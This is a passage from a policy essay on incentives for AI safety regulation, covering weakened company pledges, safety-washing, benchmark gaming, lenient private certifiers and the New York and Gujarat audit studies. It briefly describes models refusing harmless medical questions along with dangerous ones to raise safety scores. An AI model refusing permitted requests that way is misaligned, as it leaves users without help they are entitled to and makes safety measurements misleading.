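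Companies can also withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and none scored above a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, so the real situation could be worse.

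A company may have an honest reason to drop such a pledge. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the company could lose its lead by pausing alone, without protecting anyone. But if a regulator had waived some of Pellam's duties in return for a promise to pause, and Pellam later dropped the promise, the public would have given up the protections those duties provided and received nothing in return.

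### Joining a program for cover

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care program in 1989, when its reputation was suffering after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made every member adopt the program's ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and through the 1990s the association never expelled one for falling short. The OSHA and EPA programs were stricter because both agencies at least screened applicants.

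*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used data from a federal register of toxic emissions for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and judged each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

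When the program began, members polluted more than nonmembers of similar size in the same lines of business, and they improved no faster afterward. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect in either direction. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a typical member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the program might not have caused.

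King and Lenox warn that such a program can act as a "smoke screen". If both good and bad companies belong, outsiders find it harder to identify the bad ones, and after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. But the study doesn't prove that companies joined for this protection. Many of the first participants were probably already in the association and had to adopt the program to stay, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later. They did show that an investor or neighbor could not take membership as a sign that a company was cleaning up faster than others.

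The nuclear industry had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. Arbel cites this as an example of an industry developing a safety culture before regulators demanded one. King and Lenox emphasize the regulator's role. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

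Responsible Care later moved in that direction. The industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report directly credited King and Lenox's research with helping the program improve.

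### How a reward could make it worse

The chemical companies joined mainly to protect their reputation. Legal relief would be a much stronger motive. Suppose looking safe already brings Pellam $2 million a year in extra sales. If it also earned a $10 million credit, it would be worth $12 million. Ren and colleagues think companies are especially prone to safety-washing when they face regulatory scrutiny, though they did not measure this.

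Even if developers are honest, a credit could also do harm by drawing effort toward whatever the regulator measures. Suppose Pellam has ten safety engineers. Five work on its filters, which the regulator tests, and five work on stopping employees from stealing the model weights, which the regulator does not test. Each group prevents 6 units of expected harm a year, for a total of 12. To earn the credit, Pellam moves three engineers from security to the filters. The test results improve, but the total falls to 10, because the filters now prevent 7 units and the smaller security team prevents only 3. If Pellam had instead hired three more engineers for the filters, the total would have risen to 13.

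Security is a realistic example of neglected work because outsiders can see so little of it. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on how much they spend to protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose that spending.

Arbel hopes that public leaderboards will help, on the grounds that no laboratory can consistently fake the achievement needed to top one. That depends on the leaderboard. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous records of AI agents' behavior from harmless ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of dangerous records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every dangerous record, and 52.7 percent of its warnings are correct because that is the share of dangerous records in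 the test. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models in the study, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent. How safe a model looks also depends on the benchmark. Among 18 models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not carrying out harmful tasks but last at recognizing harmless records. Developers who could choose which result to submit would choose the more flattering one.

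Measuring only how often a model refuses dangerous requests would be a mistake for a similar reason. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more of these requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Pellam could raise its score by refusing harmless requests from medical students along with dangerous ones from terrorists.

### How a reward could make it better

A developer that applies for a credit has to take risks that it can avoid in its marketing. The law forbids deceptive advertising, but nobody can prove that a slogan such as "safety is our priority" is false. To get a credit, Pellam might have to state that expert testers with a week of access obtain dangerous answers in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Auditors could repeat the test, and the government could punish Pellam for lying.

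A false claim is a bad bet for a developer if

dL > G

where G is what the developer gains from the claim, d is the chance that someone exposes it, and L is everything the developer then loses, including any credit it has to repay. Suppose a misleading advertisement earns Pellam $2 million and has a 2 percent chance of exposure. Only a loss of more than $100 million would deter it. A false application would earn Pellam $12 million, but if auditors had a 50 percent chance of exposing it, a loss of $24 million would be enough. The credit makes lying six times as profitable but 25 times as likely to fail. If auditors exposed only one false application in ten, the necessary loss would rise to $120 million, and the credit would make the problem worse.

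Penalties in American AI law are low by this standard. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If Pellam paid the maximum fine and returned the $10 million credit, it would lose $11 million, less than half the amount needed to deter it.

The EU can fine Pellam up to 3 percent of its turnover, or about $24 million. Suppose Pellam avoids an evaluation that would have cost it $9 million in delays by falsely claiming that a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one. The maximum fine would deter this if the AI Office had a better than 38 percent chance of catching it. The office has a small staff and may struggle to reach that.

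Whistleblowers could help catch false claims at little expense, because employees often know when a claim is false. The law creating the credit could protect anyone who reports a false application and disqualify companies that use contracts to silence their staff. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing one such contract, a non-disparagement agreement.

Fines for broken promises encourage companies to promise less. Under the Illinois liability bill, for example, a developer's safest course would be to write a safety protocol that it could hardly fail to follow. A credit that depends on test results avoids this problem because a vague application would earn nothing.

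Fines can't prevent relabeling, however, because the scores are true. The regulator has to ask for a better comparison, one that shows how each model performs with and without its safeguards. Suppose Pellam's old model makes harmful mistakes in 10 percent of tasks without monitoring and 1 percent with it. A more capable new model makes them in 4 percent of tasks without monitoring and 0.8 percent with it. The rate with monitoring has fallen, but monitoring now stops only 80 percent of the mistakes instead of 90 percent. Users benefit from the stronger model, but Pellam has not earned a reward for its safeguards, and the new model may be more dangerous in other ways.

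Testing each model with and without its safeguards would reveal the difference. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such rules voluntarily, since researchers have often dropped them once a benchmark became popular. A regulator could make the comparison a condition of the credit. It could also change some of the tests each year without notice and inspect a few other areas at random, such as the security of the weights, to keep Pellam from moving engineers away from work the tests do not cover.

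## Would certifiers compete to approve the minimum?

Certifiers probably would compete to approve the minimum if developers could choose and pay them and every certificate brought the same legal relief. Private car inspectors in New York and pollution auditors in India were lenient with their customers under similar arrangements. But an experiment in India showed that a government can prevent much of this leniency by changing who assigns, pays and checks the auditors.

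### Why leniency wins customers

Suppose Pellam, the imaginary developer, can apply to a strict certifier, which would give it a 50 percent chance of passing, or a lenient one, which would give it 90 percent. If a certificate brings a credit worth $10 million, the better odds are worth

(0.9 − 0.5) × $10 million = $4 million

to Pellam. If the strict certifier charges $1 million, the lenient one can charge almost $5 million and still win the business. Without the credit, a certificate might bring only $2 million in extra sales, and leniency would be worth just $800,000.

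Legal relief also removes a check on lenient certifiers. If a hospital learns that a certifier passes nearly everyone, it can ignore that certifier's certificates, so a bad reputation eventually costs the certifier money. But a court applying a safe harbor would have to treat every licensed certifier's approval alike.

Even without a bribe, a certifier can go easy on a customer by running shorter tests or accepting a plausible excuse for a bad result. The temptation is greater when there are few customers. If five frontier developers share three certifiers, losing one client could cost a certifier half its income.

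### Competing private regulators

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known case for letting private regulators compete. They proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what regulation should achieve and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one but could switch whenever it liked. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would draw investors and engineers into inventing better ways to oversee AI, which they think governments do badly.

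In this plan, private regulators compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because each must meet the government's safety targets to keep its license. That could work for self-driving cars, since a government can count the accidents involving each regulator's clients. Checking whether a regulator meets its targets is much harder for catastrophes that have not happened yet. In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, experts would judge whether a regulator's tests justify high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make toxins. A regulator could do somewhat worse work for years before the experts noticed.

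Hadfield and Clark recognize that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis, which were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. They also concede that two or three AI companies would be too few to sustain a competitive market of regulators.

Congress is considering a version of this idea. The FRONTIER Act, a successor to the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier of their choice. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that competition would reward good work because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but developers may also avoid verifiers known for being strict.

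### Would Ball's plan stop the race?

Ball took much of his plan from Hadfield and Clark but made participation voluntary, with protection from lawsuits as the reward. His main defense against a race to the bottom is that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if the government revokes its license for negligence, including clients that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

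This threat may be too weak. Suppose the lenient certifier has three clients, each with a 2 percent chance of a major accident in a given year, and the government always revokes the certifier's license after an accident. The chance of revocation is then about 6 percent a year. If Pellam would lose $10 million of protection while it found another certifier, its expected loss is about $590,000, much less than the $4 million it gains from leniency. Pellam would have to lose $68 million for its expected loss to equal that gain.

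The threat would be stronger if revocation also exposed clients to lawsuits over accidents that had already happened. Ball does not specify whether it would. If it did, and the courts found Pellam careless, its 2 percent chance of a $500 million accident could cost it an expected $10 million a year, which would outweigh the benefit of using the lenient certifier.

The government may also hesitate to use this power. If the lenient certifier attracted three of the five frontier developers, revoking its license would strip protection from most of the industry at once, so the certifier would become harder to punish as it gained clients. Ball calls the mechanism a "blunt instrument" and intends it for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was only slightly too lenient would face little risk of losing its license.

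Ball suggests other safeguards. The government would audit certifiers and renew their licenses periodically. Lawmakers could make certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limit the proportion of staff who came from it. The staffing rules address personal loyalties, but certifiers would still need AI companies as customers. Lawmakers could also end the protection for accidents above a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. That would restore some of developers' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

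### What car inspectors did

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010 to examine whether a car was more likely to pass if the tester had rivals within 0.2 miles, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood.

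Each additional rival raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect. This is discouraging for AI because much of the pressure to be lenient could appear as soon as developers had a second certifier to choose from.

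Garages had a reason to please drivers. An owner whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and a garage could earn far more from repairs than from the test, which cost $11 or $27 depending on the area. An AI certifier that also sold consulting would have a similar reason to please its clients.

The study was observational, so areas with more garages might differ in other ways. But Bennett and colleagues found several patterns that are hard to explain unless garages were cheating. Competition made no difference at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles and had no customers to lose. It had little effect on results for cars from 2001 or later, because stricter rules made their tests harder to manipulate. New garages, which needed to attract customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

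The threat of losing a license did not eliminate the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Together, the revocations and suspensions equaled about 1.5 percent of the testers in the study.

### What changed the auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor since 1996. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

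Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
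3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than a very good result. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

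The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Better checking can therefore change what companies do as well as what auditors write. But the regulator already had a record of punishing polluters, and had cut off water or power to about 10 percent of the sampled factories at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might achieve less if the government ignored them.

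Duflo and colleagues cannot tell how much each change contributed, since every factory in the new system got all of them. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, repeat checks are a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Higher pay does not help much if a factory can offer a bribe and nobody checks the results. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. A law that adopted only the cheapest change might therefore provide little of the benefit.

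### Why a bounty can backfire

A government could instead pay private regulators for every careless company they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested this idea in *Both Eyes Open*, using a model based on Han and colleagues' AI race model, in which developers can move faster by skipping precautions. Each regulator can choose to be thorough, which catches a careless company 60 percent of the time but costs 1 unit more than being lax, which catches none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how careful to be.

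If a regulator earns a bounty only for catching careless companies, a thorough one that deters carelessness earns nothing. Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", under which the regulator receives the money in advance and must return it if the government finds that the regulator missed a careless company. The table shows the regulator's profit under each scheme with a payment of 1.2 units.

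| What companies do | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: cheap | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take precautions only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of this size never makes thorough work the better choice. The vigilant payment does in the last row, where companies respond to the quality of the regulator. The payment g has to satisfy

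g > c / (1 − p²)

where c is the extra cost of being thorough and p is the chance that a cheap regulator catches a careless company anyway. With c at 1 and p at zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If cheap regulators caught 30 percent, it would have to exceed about 1.1.

In simulations, bounties changed almost nothing. Vigilant payments made many regulators thorough and companies more careful, but some regulators still slacked off. As the first row shows, if companies take precautions whatever happens, a regulator that skips the work still gets the payment and earns 1.2 instead of 0.2. Regulators then relax, which can let careless companies return.

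The model assigns companies to regulators, so it leaves out the problem that worries critics most, which is that companies could shop for a lenient regulator. It also leaves out collusion and assumes that the government can find the violations a regulator missed. For AI, its lesson is therefore about how to pay certifiers once they have been assigned. For example, the government could hold back $300,000 of a $1 million fee for a year and keep it if a repeat test found a serious flaw that the certifier should have caught.

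### Which remedies suit five developers?

Frontier AI has about five leading developers and few qualified auditors, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. Some remedies depend more than others on how many companies and auditors there are.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main difficulty with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers could not shop for leniency | Few certifiers may be free of conflicts |
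| Pooled fees | Certifiers would not depend on pleasing a client | Developers or taxpayers must fill the pool |
| Repeat checks | False passes would be easier to discover | The checkers must be as skilled as the certifiers |
| Loss of license | Certifiers would risk their whole business | The government may be unable to spare one |
| Liability for the certifier | Certifiers would share the cost of accidents | A catastrophe would cost far more than they own |

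Random assignment works even with three certifiers, but a voluntary scheme needs an extra rule. If one of the three is lenient and Pellam can withdraw and reapply whenever it draws a strict one, it has a 70 percent chance of getting the lenient one within three tries. The government should count a withdrawal after assignment as a failure. It could also assign certifiers for a fixed term of perhaps three years, because teams that changed every year would spend much of their time learning how Pellam's systems work.

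Pooled fees would cost little by the industry's standards. At $1 million per audit, auditing five developers once a year would take a pool of $5 million. The Gujarat experiment used money the researchers had raised, so it did not test whether companies would accept such a charge, but a legislature could make payment a condition of applying for credit for safeguards.

Repeat checks need a different design from Gujarat's. If the government fully rechecked one developer in five each year, a bad certificate would have about a 51 percent chance of going unchecked for three years. Repeating a few tests at every developer would be better. If a certifier reports 50 test results, ten of them false, and the government repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has a 92 percent chance of including at least one false result. Comparing the results will be harder than for pollution, because they also depend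 on the testers' skill. The certifier would have to keep a full record of its methods and a copy of the exact version it tested.

The threat of revoking a certifier's license is much less credible when there are only three certifiers. New York could close 66 garages with little effect on drivers, but an AI regulator that closed one certifier would lose a third of its certification capacity. Smaller penalties, such as withholding part of a fee or assigning the certifier fewer developers, are easier to use.

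The failure of the credit rating agencies strengthens the case for making certifiers liable for accidents, but a certifier can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a lenient approval raises the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. That adds $5 million in expected damage, but a certifier with $20 million in assets would expect to lose only $200,000. If it makes $300,000 from keeping the client, it still profits from being lenient. Compulsory insurance would help, although the premiums might drive away the few qualified auditors there are.

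Gujarat's combination of assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks is therefore the most promising. It does not need a large market, and pooled fees and repeat checks could work even with a single private certifier. The combination would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, but certifiers could still compete for a license, or for a larger share of the assignments, by showing that their tests found more of the flaws planted by the government.

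### The case for government testing

Once the government can competently repeat a certifier's tests, it may not need the certifier. Hadfield and Clark argue that watching five or ten private regulators is easier than watching 1,000 AI companies, but that advantage disappears if there are only five frontier developers to watch.

King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already develops tests for advanced models but has no power to regulate. The earlier federal draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center. Even a quarter of that would provide $5 million for testing each of the five leading developers, enough for several audits at $1 million apiece. King would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials and have the center supply methods that both government and industry could use.

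Bova and colleagues also compared private regulators with a government that regulated directly and caught careless companies just as well. The government reduced risk more because it never reduced its effort to save money. For the same reason, it slowed development even when the danger was low enough that society would have preferred speed. They prefer private regulators when the size of the risk is uncertain. But they find that overregulation matters less when an accident would do great harm to outsiders, as a catastrophe would. This strengthens the case for government testing of frontier AI.

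The main objection is that governments may not be able to do the work. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies can attract enough top engineers or take the financial risks needed to invent new tools. Budgets are also vulnerable to politics. Hadfield and Clark note that government inspectors had repeatedly warned of weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. But the objection also applies to relying on private certifiers, because someone in government has to know when the certifiers are wrong.

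Dividing the work would make sense. Private teams could spend months inside a company examining its records and systems, while government testers checked some of the results, ran a few secret tests of their own and decided whether to grant the credit. A certifier would then have less to sell, since its approval alone would not bring Pellam $10 million.

### Governments compete too

A government can also be lenient to attract or keep developers. If one state accepted certificates from a lenient certifier and offered generous legal protection in return, AI companies might move jobs and data centers there, and other states might feel pressure to do the same.

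Hadfield and Clark describe how this could happen between countries. In their global market, each government decides which private regulators to accept. A company whose regulator is licensed in only some countries can save money by persuading other governments to accept that regulator, and those governments may give in to keep the company's products. Hadfield and Clark also see benefits, because companies could satisfy many countries through one regulator without an international treaty, and poorer countries could rely on richer countries' oversight. But if a rich country's oversight were lax, the poorer countries relying on it would have lax oversight too.

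This is still mostly a prediction, and a lenient government can waive only its own rules. A developer that moved its headquarters out of Illinois would still need the Illinois audit if it sold its models there, so states with large markets can more easily be strict than states with small ones. Competition between countries may be harder to limit. Bova and colleagues warn that large economies are unlikely to enforce rules that put them behind their rivals.

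A single national standard would prevent states from undercutting one another, which is one reason Ball prefers a federal version of his plan. The FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. That would stop states from attracting developers with easier audits, but also from requiring stricter ones if the federal verifiers became too lenient.
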